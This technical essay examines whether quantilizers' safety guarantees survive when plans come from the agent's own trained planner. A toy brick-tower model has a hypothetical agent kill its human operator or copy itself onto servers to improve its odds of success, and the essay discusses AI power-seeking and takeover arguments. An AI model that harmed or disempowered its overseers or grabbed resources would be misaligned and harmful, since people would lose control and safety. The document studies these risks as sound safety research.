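# Quantilizer guarantees when the base distribution comes from the agent's own planner

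## What a quantilizer guarantees and what it assumes

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of artificial agent that pursues a goal by picking a plan at random from the best-scoring few percent of some stock of plans, whereas a maximizer takes the plan with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop in 2016. The idea is appealing because of a simple theorem, which says that if the plans in the stock do little harm on average, the plans a quantilizer picks do, on average, at most a fixed multiple of that average, even when the goal leaves out things its designers never thought of.

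The theorem takes the base distribution as given. Taylor suggested using plans that a human might carry out. But a capable agent mostly makes its own plans, either by searching through many possibilities or by running a trained model that has learned which kinds of plan do well. These plans have already been through a lot of selection. If the quantilizer draws from them, how much of the guarantee is left?

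The *planner* is the search procedure or trained model inside the agent that produces candidate plans. On a given task, it is more likely to produce some plans than others, and these probabilities make up its *proposal distribution*, π. The *score*, U, is the agent's own imperfect measure of how good a plan is. The *cost*, c, is the harm a plan does that the score leaves out. Cost is never negative, and a plan with zero cost is exactly as good as its score.

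Taylor's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. The score U is profit, and the cost c is the crash. The agent can calculate U for any plan, but nobody can write down c, because anyone who could would have included it in U.

### The definition and the proof

Besides the score, a quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a probability p(a), and a number q between 0 and 1, the fraction of base probability to keep. It ranks the plans from best score to worst and keeps plans from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of those plans at random, in proportion to base probability. Here is an example with four plans and q = 0.1.

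| Plan | Score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| D | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |

Plans A and B together use 0.07 of the allowance of 0.1, and each becomes ten times as likely as under the base distribution. Plan C straddles the threshold, so it gets only the remaining 0.03, which becomes a probability of 0.3. Plan D, which the base distribution would have produced four times out of five, now has probability zero. The quantilizer still picks the top-scoring plan only one time in five.

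If several plans tie at the threshold, the definition needs a rule for dividing the leftover probability among them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied plans in an arbitrary order, while the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the leftover in proportion to base probability. Nothing below depends on this choice. At q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to plans with nonzero base probability.

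The proof of the guarantee takes two lines. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. Then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every plan } a,$$

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_p[c].$$

The top line follows from the construction, which gives a plan above the threshold probability exactly p(a)/q, a plan on the threshold that much or less, and a plan below it zero. Multiplying both sides by the cost and summing over all plans gives the bottom line. This step requires that cost is never negative, because multiplying by a negative number would flip the inequality. The ratio Q(a)/p(a), which is how many times likelier a plan is under Q than under p, is called the *density ratio*. TheGUARANTEE follows from the quantilizer keeping this ratio at or below 1/q for every plan.

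Suppose one in 10,000 plans drawn from the base distribution leads to disaster. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's probability of disaster is at most 100 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100.

The probability of disaster reaches 1 in 100 only in the worst case, where every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If disaster is unrelated to score, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000, and if every disastrous plan scores below the top 1%, it falls to zero. The worst case is plausible because plans that game the score by exploiting something the designers left out will tend to rank near the top, which is also the reason to worry about maximizers.

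The bound can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. If 3 plans in 100 from the base were disastrous, the same arithmetic would give a probability of at most 3, which is already true because no probability exceeds 1.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the idea with apples. If one apple in a big heap is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected it. A quantilizer similarly relies on a class of plans without relying on any single plan in the class. A maximizer can't do this because it always picks the apple that looks best, even when that apple is the rotten one.

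### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proves an optimality theorem for quantilizers. Suppose all we know about the cost function is that its average under the base distribution is at most k. Then no rule that matches the quantilizer's worst-case expected cost gets a higher expected score.

Let S be any rule for choosing plans. The worst cost function for S puts all the cost on the plan a* whose probability S has raised by the largest factor. It assigns a* a cost of k/p(a*) and every other plan a cost of zero. The average cost under the base is then exactly k, as required, and the expected cost under S is k times S(a*)/p(a*). So the worst-case cost of any rule is k times its largest density ratio. To keep the worst case at or below k/q, a rule has to keep S(a) at or below p(a)/q for every plan a, and this cap is where the randomness comes from. The highest expected score under the cap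 comes from the quantilizer, which gives the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

A rule that always picks the same plan does very badly by this measure. If the base gives that plan a probability of one in a billion, the density ratio is a billion. Adding a penalty for unusual plans to the score doesn't fix this by itself, because the agent still picks the single plan with the best total. Carey argues that algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation have this problem, and that their possible loss is unbounded when plans vary continuously, because each exact plan then has probability zero under the base.

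Excluding the very highest-scoring plans as well would slightly weaken a quantilizer's guarantee and lower its expected score. People new to quantilizers often suggest this because the most extreme plans seem suspicious. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% has a maximum density ratio of 10 relative to the base distribution. A rule that draws from between the 90th and 99th percentiles uses only 9% of the base, so its maximum ratio is 1/0.09, or about 11. That rule could still be better in practice if one had good reason to think that the hidden costs are concentrated in the top 1%, but the theorem is meant for cases where one knows nothing about the cost function. With enough knowledge of how the score goes wrong, one could work out the best percentile to aim for and wouldn't need to randomize.

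There is another way to read the same result. Treat the score as an estimate of a plan's true value, U − c, that on average overshoots by at most k across the base. A quantilizer's true performance is then guaranteed to be at least

$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

A smaller q therefore raises the average score but also raises the bound on hidden cost. Suppose the base has an average score of 10 and an average hidden cost of at most 0.1, the top tenth of plans average 14, and the top hundredth average 16. Copying the base guarantees an average of at least 9.9 after subtracting hidden cost. Keeping the top tenth guarantees 14 − 1 = 13. Keeping the top hundredth guarantees only 16 − 10 = 6, because the bound on hidden cost rises from 1 to 10 while the average score rises only from 14 to 16. If all plans had nearly the same score, copying the base would give the best guarantee. Quantilizing improves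 on copying when the base fairly often produces plans that score well above its average.

### Hidden effects that can be good as well as bad

Everything so far assumes that what the score leaves out can only be harmful. Carey worked out what happens without this assumption. In Carey's framework, a plan's true performance is its score plus a hidden term, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden term averages at least −k over the base distribution. Whether a quantilizer has a guarantee then depends on how large the hidden term can be in each direction.

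If a plan's hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but can do at most some amount m of good, a weaker guarantee still holds, and the quantilizer is still the optimal rule. The guarantee drops by a further m(1 − q)/q, which is 99 times m at q = 0.01. It drops because hidden good in some of the base's plans can offset hidden harm in others, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful plans and discard the good ones.

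If hidden harm is instead bounded and hidden good is unbounded, a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is the wrong choice. A single enormously beneficial plan at the bottom of the ranking could make the base's average look acceptable even if every other plan did the maximum harm, so the average gives no information about the plans the quantilizer keeps. An agent might as well maximize the score and accept the worst loss, or copy the base. Which of these has the better guarantee depends on how the worst loss compares with k.

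Carey proved that when hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, every strategy except copying the base can do infinitely badly. Any other strategy makes some plan more likely than it is under the base and another less likely. An enormous hidden harm on the first plan can be balanced by an enormous hidden benefit on the second, which leaves the base's average unchanged but makes the strategy's expected performance as bad as one likes.

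Which case is the realistic one? For a narrow task with a well-understood score it seems reasonable that the surprises would mostly be unpleasant, and then the original theorem applies. For an agent acting freely in the world it's much less clear. Everyday actions have remote consequences that nobody can trace, some of them perhaps very large, and a sufficiently good predictor might be able to tell which are which. MIRI's announcement concedes the point: Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. (They also behave poorly over repeated decisions, which is a separate problem.)

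Defining cost differently rescues the theorem. Let the cost of a plan be the amount by which it turns out worse than doing nothing, or zero if it turns out better. Cost is then never negative, so the proof works. But the base's good outcomes no longer offset its bad ones, so its expected cost may be large even if the base is harmless on balance, and a bound of 1/q times a large number gives little assurance. The rest of the discussion uses this definition, which makes it a fairly strong claim that a base has low expected cost.

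### Why human behaviour was the suggested base

The original proposal was to get a low expected cost by drawing the base distribution from human behavior. In MIRI's description, the base, written γ, might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The result would be a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score would pull the agent towards outcomes that people want but might not have reached by themselves, while γ would keep it among things that people do. This γ is the *trusted base*, and trust in it was supposed to address two separate worries.

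People attempt most ordinary tasks many times, and the attempts rarely end in catastrophe. That record is evidence about the average cost, E_γ[c], that doesn't depend on anyone having listed the possible harms. This is valuable because the trouble with the score is that no one can list them. Carey explains the reasoning in terms of teaching, where a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but then has to show them in the demonstrations. Someone who asks for a faster route to the airport may forget to mention pedestrians, but has avoided them on every previous drive.

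The other worry is bizarre plans that score well. In an example from MIRI's announcement, a system meant to cure cancer finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. That plan may score very highly, but a human doctor would almost never carry it out, so γ gives it a tiny probability, which the quantilizer can multiply by at most 1/q. The same reasoning applies to seizing control of resources, which would seem to score well under many goals.

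Quantilizers are a formal version of satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. In a list of research problems, Taylor et al. (2016) call the general aim "mild optimization", meaning that an agent stops once it has achieved its goal pretty well. The standard objection to satisficers is that building a maximizer and delegating the job to it is a very effective way to clear the threshold, and nothing in the definition discourages it. A quantilizer over human actions limits how often this happens. If one human attempt in a billion at some task would consist of writing and launching a powerful maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million attempts, even if it doesn't understand why this would be a bad idea.

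That answer depends on the one-in-a-billion figure, which is a property of the base distribution γ. Under a different base distribution, handing the job to a maximizer might be a common plan.

The cap also applies to good plans. If one human attempt in a billion would contain a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million tries. For a decent chance of finding it, the quantilizer would need q near one in a billion, and the bound on harm would then be about a billion times the human rate, which is almost certainly vacuous. This limitation of the human base is the main reason to draw from a planner instead, since a planner might produce the cure routinely.

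The selection step of a quantilizer seems a little easier to build than two sources suggest. A contributor to a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. But given an *imitator*, a model trained to predict what the trusted humans would do, one can draw 100 plans from it and return the one with the best score. The chance that a given plan is returned can't exceed the chance that it turns up among the 100 draws, which is at most 100 times its base probability, so this procedure has the same bound on cost as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. It needs 1/q draws, so it takes a lot of computation when q is very small. The hard part is getting an imitator whose plans are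 as harmless as those of the people it imitates.

### Selection counted in bits

A common measure of how hard an agent is optimizing is the number of bits of selection it applies. Keeping the better half of a set of plans is one bit, keeping the best quarter is two, and keeping the top fraction q is log2(1/q). That is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

The same number appears in the *KL divergence*, which is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of its density ratio to another. Every plan that a quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times more likely (leaving aside a plan that straddles the threshold), so the logarithm of the ratio is log2(1/q) for each of them, and so is the average. For most other rules the average and the maximum differ, sometimes by a lot, and the bound on cost scales with the maximum ratio.

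Counting bits also shows how similar a quantilizer is to a maximizer with limited output. If we number plans drawn from the base distribution and let a perfect maximizer choose any of the first 100, it will do roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Naming its choice takes about 6.6 bits. Some people have taken this similarity as a criticism, because if a quantilizer is just a maximizer that may output only a few bits, it adds little to the old proposal of keeping a dangerous agent in a box and restricting its output.

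The criticism is right about the equivalence but leaves out that the bits are measured relative to the base, which produced the numbered list. If the base is human behaviour, 6.6 bits give something like the best of 100 human attempts, which is useful and not very frightening. If the base is random computer programs, a program 30 bits long has a probability of about one in a billion, so a quantilizer that applies 30 bits of selection can reach any such program, including a harmful one if there is one that short. If the base is the output of a powerful search, 6.6 bits give the best of 100 results of that search. The log2(1/q) figure doesn't count any selection that went into making the base.

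### The proof holds for any base

Neither line of the proof mentions people. The argument uses the way a quantilizer reassigns probability and the fact that cost is never negative, and it goes through for any base distribution whatever. In particular one may put the planner's proposal distribution π where the human base γ used to be:

$$E_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_\pi[c].$$

This is true for both weak and strong planners, but the guarantee may give little protection. If a planner is so strong that it always returns the highest-scoring plan, its proposal distribution puts probability 1 on that plan. A quantilizer that draws from this distribution returns the same plan whatever the value of q, so it behaves exactly like the maximizer it was meant to replace. The theorem still holds, but it only bounds the quantilizer's expected cost at 1/q times the base's, which here is the expected cost of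 a maximizer.

The optimality theorem carries over in the same way. Quantilizing over π is the best available rule for an agent that knows only a limit on E_π[c], but the result is reassuring only if that limit is low. MIRI warned in general terms in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the base, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open the question of how to estimate the base's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. A new planner lacks the long record that exists for human behaviour, and it has been choosing plans using the same score, or something close to it, whose errors the quantilizer was supposed to withstand.

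## The view that no guarantee survives a strong planner

The most pessimistic view is that the guarantee becomes worthless once a strong planner supplies the plans. People who hold this view don't dispute the theorem, but they object that nobody has bounded the average harm of the plans the planner proposes, which is the quantity E_π[c] on the theorem's right-hand side.

### What the bound is worth over a planner's proposals

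Suppose 5% of a planner's proposals are harmful, and a harmful plan has cost 1 while any other plan has cost 0. With q = 0.1, the bound on the probability of harm is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. If 10% of the proposals are harmful, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. In the 5% case, raising q lowers the bound, but no setting of q guarantees less than a 5% chance of harm. The bound reaches that minimum at q = 1, where the quantilizer copies the planner. Quantilizing limits how much harm the last selection step can add, but it isn't meant to remove harm already in the base distribution.

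As with any base distribution, the true rate of harm may be well below the bound. A pessimist would expect it to be close to the bound, because a strong planner's proposals already get most of the score that honest plans can achieve, so one that scores much higher than the rest probably does so by exploiting a mistake in the score. Quantilizing works best when honest high-scoring plans far outnumber those that exploit a mistake, and no method of selecting from the top-scoring plans will help if all of them are harmful.

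A quantilizer stops randomizing once the best-scoring plan has a probability of at least q under π, because that plan then makes up the entire top q fraction that the quantilizer samples from. With q = 0.1, this happens if the planner returns that plan in one run out of ten, even if the other nine runs return different plans. A human base distribution seldom has this problem, because human plans for a complicated task differ in many details. A strong search that runs repeatedly on the same task may well keep arriving at the same answer.

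A random draw from the base distribution must be safe, and a draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. Random draws from human behaviour seem safe, but on very hard tasks even the top 1% are unlikely to succeed. A strong planner's top 1% are likely to succeed, but the selection that made the planner strong is a reason to doubt that a random draw from it is safe.

One kind of base can also gradually turn into the other. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers a base made by training a model on human text and then prompting it for the plan of a good and capable person. A commenter suggests improving such a model by adding its own outputs to its training data, so that the rewards it expects gradually rise. The quantilizer can keep the same q while its base changes from nearly human plans to plans shaped by the model's own earlier selections. The post's author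 replies that there could well be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. Another commenter expects the trade-off between q and safety to matter less than the chance that the training distribution wasn't safe to begin with.

### Maximizing inside the planner

A rule that makes an agent's final choice mild doesn't make the agent mild, because it doesn't constrain the thinking that leads up to that choice. *Mild optimization*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that this thinking contains many steps where taking the highest-ranking option would be just as easy as taking a random good one.

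Suppose an agent is asked to raise a shop's revenue. It drafts 100 plans, and for each one it calls a subroutine that sets prices to maximize predicted revenue. If the predicted revenue is far too high for some strange price list, the subroutine will tend to choose that list, and all 100 drafts will contain it. Picking at random from the best ten drafts will then vary other details, such as the window display, but not the prices.

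The article allows an exception for an agent that does all its thinking locally, using fixed and known algorithms that don't maximize, and that sets up nothing cleverer than a pocket calculator to act for it. A large trained planner is far from meeting these conditions. There is also no sharp boundary around what counts as delegating to another optimizer, since even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and many devices fall between a thermostat and a full artificial agent.

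*Mild optimization* says that quantilizers are less likely than satisficers to hand the job to a maximizer. But that protection depends on a human base distribution, in which such plans are rare. A planner that has learned that running an optimizer gets results would often propose doing so. If a fifth of its proposals involve launching an optimizer and q = 0.1, the upper bound on the probability that the quantilizer launches one is 0.2/0.1, or 200%, which is no constraint at all.

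### The tower of bricks

The argument so far shows only that a planner's proposals could be harmful. A toy game by Thomas Kwa illustrates one way they might become harmful, even when the system started out with an extremely strong aversion to the harmful act.

An agent has to build a tower of N bricks in N steps while a human operator is present. At each step it does one of four things, independently of what it did before:

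| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Place a normal brick | 1/4 |
| Place a wobbly brick | 1/4 |
| Press a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick | p = 10⁻²⁰ |
| Do nothing | 1/2 − p |

The tiny p represents safety training that has made the harmful act very unlikely. Capability training then makes the agent succeed every time. Kwa models this as conditioning on success, which means discarding every run that fails to produce a tower and keeping the rest in their original proportions. A quantilizer does the same if finished towers score 1, unfinished ones score 0, and q equals the fraction of runs that succeed.

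In one variant, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. A step without killing then succeeds with probability 1/2, and a step of any kind with probability 1/2 + p, so

$$P(\text{no killing} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{(1/2)^N}{(1/2+p)^N} = \frac{1}{(1+2p)^N}.$$

This falls to one half at N = ln 2/(2p), or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks, which fits Kwa's rounder figure of 10²⁰. The operator is therefore safe with any tower that anyone would build.

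In the other variant, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if the agent has placed a wobbly brick while the operator is alive. A run without killing now succeeds only if all N bricks are normal, which has probability (1/4)^N. A run in which the agent first presses the button at step k needs normal bricks before that, but afterwards either sort will do, because nobody is left to knock the tower over. Its probability is

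$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{k-1} p \left(\tfrac12+p\right)^{N-k}.$$

Adding this up over every k from 1 to N and dividing by (1/4)^N gives the odds of killing, given success:

$$\frac{4p}{1+4p}\left[(2+4p)^N-1\right] \approx 4p \cdot 2^N.$$

The odds double with each extra brick. Here are the resulting probabilities that the agent kills the operator.

| Bricks | Wobbly bricks are fine | Clumsy operator |
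|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 50 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00005 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4% |
| 65 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60% |
| 75 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 99.93% |

The two variants have the same actions with the same probabilities, but the button affects later steps differently. In the variant where wobbly bricks are fine, pressing it places one brick and changes nothing else. In the variant with a clumsy operator, pressing it doubles the number of moves that work at every later step, so a run with an early killing is enormously more likely to pass the filter. Kwa expects real actions that increase an agent's power to have this second kind of effect, and gives the example of an agent copying itself onto 1,000 servers, which widens its options for as long as the copies run.

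More safety training of the same kind helps very little. Making p a million times smaller moves the point at which killing becomes more likely than not from 65 bricks to 85. To keep killing less likely than not for a tower of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The result also holds for a less clumsy operator. If each wobbly brick brings the tower down only half the time, the odds of killing grow by a factor of 4/3 per brick instead of 2, and killing becomes more likely than not at 153 bricks.

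None of this contradicts the quantilizer theorem. Before any filtering, the chance that the agent presses the button at some point in 75 steps is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. With the clumsy operator, about one run in 10⁴² succeeds, so conditioning on success is a quantilizer with q near 10⁻⁴², and its bound on the probability of killing is about 7 × 10²³. Where wobbly bricks are fine, q is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ and the bound is about 28,000, even though the true probability is around 10⁻¹⁸. Both bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, so under this much selection the theorem can't be used to distinguish a safe case from a lethal one.

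Suppose the successful runs are the proposals of a finished planner, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among them. The quantilizer nominally applies only 3.3 bits of selection. But every proposal is a completed tower with the same score, so it picks one at random, and with a clumsy operator and 75 bricks, 99.93% of its picks involve a killing. The roughly 140 bits of selection that made killings so common were applied earlier, while the planner was being made.

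Kwa acknowledges that the game leaves a lot out, including human oversight and whatever biases training gives an agent about which plans to choose. The game shows that a very small starting probability of harm isn't enough by itself to keep a planner's harm rate low, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

### Whether most successful plans are dangerous

Some people think that for practically all sufficiently hard tasks, most plans that would succeed are dangerous. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some feat far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). He expects that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone.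 Such a feat needs knowledge and technology that could do a lot of other damage, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Humans are made of usable matter, depend on resources the plan could use, and might build a rival system.

On this account, the danger comes from the task, whatever kind of agent performs it. Bensinger also argues that current machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly drawn plans more than the plans of very clever humans. If both claims are right, nearly all of a strong planner's proposals for a hard enough task are lethal, and no value of q helps.

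Alex Turner, whose earlier theorems are among the main formal results on power-seeking, disputes the reasoning in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. *Instrumental convergence* usually refers to the claim that most goals would give an agent reason to do similar things, such as acquiring power. Bensinger's claim is about most plans that succeed, and Turner calls it *success-conditioned convergence*. Saying what "most" plans are like requires giving each plan a weight, and any choice of weights assumes something about how a system comes up with plans. Weighting by length is one such assumption, and a system averse to lying would have different weights.

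In Turner's view, the world does determine how much success a planner has to give up to be safe, which is called the *alignment tax*. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is harmful and works 90% of the time, while the best harmless plan works 85% of the time. The tax is then five percentage points. The planner Turner calls "pure success" takes whichever plan is most likely to work, so it chooses the harmful one. A planner that reliably rules out harmful plans chooses the harmless one, although both planners had the same plans available. The danger would lie wholly in the task only if no safe plan could succeed at all.

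Kwa's game illustrates Turner's point. The equal chances of placing normal and wobbly bricks depend on the agent, unlike the operator's clumsiness, which is part of the world. Suppose the agent has learned to avoid wobbly bricks and places them 1% of the time and normal ones 49% of the time. This more capable agent gains much less from killing the operator, which now raises the chance of success at each later step by only about 2%. It takes 2,052 bricks instead of 65 before killing becomes more likely than not.

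A commenter on Turner's post replies that it isn't enough to show that a safe weighting is possible in principle. The commenter compares the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone with equipment that tracked every molecule could work the door to trap more than 55% of the gas on one side. Simply shutting the door won't do this, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the gas are that uneven. Dangerous plans may likewise outnumber safe ones so heavily that ordinary training is like simply shutting the door. The commenter claims only that Turner's argument leaves this possibility open.

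Turner grants that a weaker conjecture might hold, namely that optimizing hard for success will by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because dangerous plans are so numerous. This conjecture is enough for the pessimist's argument, since a strong planner is by definition one that people have optimized hard for success. But nobody can establish it by reasoning about plans alone, because it is a conjecture about what training does.

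Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the claim about goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals but argues that it doesn't follow that agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other things, such as fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that artificial agents would lack such competing concerns or hold them too weakly.

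The best-known theorems don't show this, because they work by counting the possible orders of the outcomes' values. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a small example with three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of them in one group and the third in another. A maximizer ends up in the larger group in four of the six possible orders. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 has the same average probability of ending up there, two thirds. Milder choice doesn't change the average because both rules favour outcomes only for their value. A trusted base distribution γ also favours some outcomes regardless of their value. If γ gave the larger group a total probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would end up there at most 1% of the time, whatever the order of the values. A planner's distribution π need not give that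 group a low probability.

Thorstad objects that counting reorderings of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. If someone can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, adding the options to blackmail or murder her greatly increases the number of reorderings that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that the person commits one. Thorstad also imagines replacing an agent's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where it can do things like count sheep for ever. By the same counting, most agents would now enter the network and stay there. Either adding harmless states is an easy fix for the danger, or the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

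This seems right about the theorems, but Thorstad's positive case for expecting better behaviour is weaker. It rests partly on the moral understanding of language models. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asking whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but only indirect evidence about what a planner proposes after long training on an imperfect score.

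The sceptics have shown that, without some account of how a particular planner selects its plans, nobody is entitled to assume that most of its proposals are harmful. But lacking an argument that the proposals are harmful is different from having a limit on the harm they could do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws this distinction when it reads the critical literature as showing that convergent power-seeking in general lacks support, not that agents won't seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines successive training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, similarly concludes that the critiques do not remove the safety concern but change what its proponents have to show empirically.

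A quantilizer's guarantee requires much more than refuting the claim that most successful plans are dangerous. A planner whose proposals are harmful 1% of the time would be a clear counterexample to that claim, but with q = 0.01 the bound on the quantilizer's chance of harm would be 100%, which is vacuous. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of harm at that q would require the planner's harm rate to be at most one in 10,000, and someone would have to know this, either by measuring the rate or deriving it from something already trusted.

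## The view that a weaker guarantee survives and can be calculated

For some planners, we can calculate an upper bound on E_π[c], the average harm of the planner's proposals. The pessimistic argument depends on our having no such bound. Many planners start out as a trusted base γ, such as a model trained to imitate people, and some procedure then shifts probability towards plans that score well. If we know how much that procedure can raise the probability of any single plan, the low average harm of γ gives us an upper bound for the planner too, though a weaker one.

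### The K/q bound

Suppose the planner makes no plan more than K times likelier than the trusted base does, so that π(a) ≤ K·γ(a) for every plan a. A quantilizer that draws from the planner's proposals then satisfies

$$Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{K}{q}\,\gamma(a) \quad \text{for every plan } a,$$

and the rest of the original proof then gives

$$E_Q[c] \;\le\; \frac{K}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

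When K = 1, the planner proposes exactly what the trusted humans would, and the original theorem applies. When K is larger, the planner's optimization and the quantilizer's count toward the same limit. If one trusted plan in a million is harmful and we can accept a 1% chance of harm, K/q can be at most 10,000. So q can be as low as 0.01 if K = 100, but only as low as 0.1 if K = 1,000. If K = 10,000, q must be 1, which means the quantilizer samples from the planner's proposals without optimizing further.

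Adding a planner doesn't improve the score achievable with the same guarantee. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the best rule with a density ratio of at most K/q relative to γ is a quantilizer that draws from γ directly and keeps the top fraction q/K. The planner does save computation. Finding a plan in the best ten-thousandth of human plans by sampling takes around 10,000 draws, and a good planner may reach a plan of that quality much sooner.

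A planner's usefulness also sets a lower bound on K. If humans would find the cure once in a billion attempts and the planner finds it half the time, K is at least 500 million. With q = 0.1, a 1% bound on harm would then require a trusted harm rate no higher than about two in a trillion. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for methods that use an imperfect reward model to choose among a language model's outputs. For any such method, some reward errors lead to bad results unless the base model already gives good outputs enough probability.

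How would anyone find out K? If the planner and the trusted base both report probabilities, computing the ratio for a particular plan is easy. But the bound needs the largest ratio over all plans, and the plan that attains it may be one that nobody has sampled yet. In practice K has to come from knowing how the planner was built. (It also has to be relative to the actual humans, so any errors in the imitator come on top.)

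### Best-of-N sampling

The cleanest case is the sampling procedure from earlier, with a planner that draws N plans from the trusted base and proposes the one with the best score. No plan becomes more than N times likelier, so K is at most N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than plan a, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two plans have the same score, the probability of proposing a is

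$$\pi(a) = F^N - (F^-)^N.$$

Best-of-N is only approximately a quantilizer. With N = 100, a rare plan at the very top of the ranking becomes 100 times likelier, one at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times likelier, and one at the 90th percentile becomes over 300 times less likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would multiply the probability of every plan in the top 1% by 100 and never pick the rest. About 63% of best-of-100 picks come from the top 1%, and nearly all the others come from just below it.

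If the planner returns the best of 1,000 draws, and a second stage runs the planner ten times and takes the best result, the outcome is exactly the best of 10,000 draws. Both stages therefore count against the single allowance. Calling the first stage "planning" and the second "mild selection" does not change the distribution.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence from the base model, and compares several methods with that limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short.

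Even with a cap of N on the density ratio, selection can favour plans that the score overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that turn images and instructions into actions, selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as N grew. Picking randomly among 75 candidates, with better-scoring ones more likely, helped only modestly. Random picking doesn't lower the cap in general either, since any rule that returns one of N draws has a density ratio of at most N.

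### Keeping the top 10% and repeating

Many search procedures select more than once. In the *cross-entropy method*, the planner draws a batch of plans, keeps a top-scoring percentage, refits its proposal distribution to those plans, and draws again. Suppose it starts from γ and keeps the top 10% each time, the refitting is exact, and the score never changes. After one round, the proposal distribution is the top 10% of γ, with the plans' relative probabilities unchanged. The second round keeps the top 10% of that, which is the top 1% of γ. After n rounds, the proposal distribution is the same as that of a single quantilizer over γ with q = 10⁻ⁿ.

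Here is what happens when one trusted plan in a million is harmful.

| Rounds | Equivalent q | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 1 (vacuous) |

Six rounds is not many for a search procedure. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that then chooses among the proposals acts as one more round, so the bound is already vacuous after five rounds of search.

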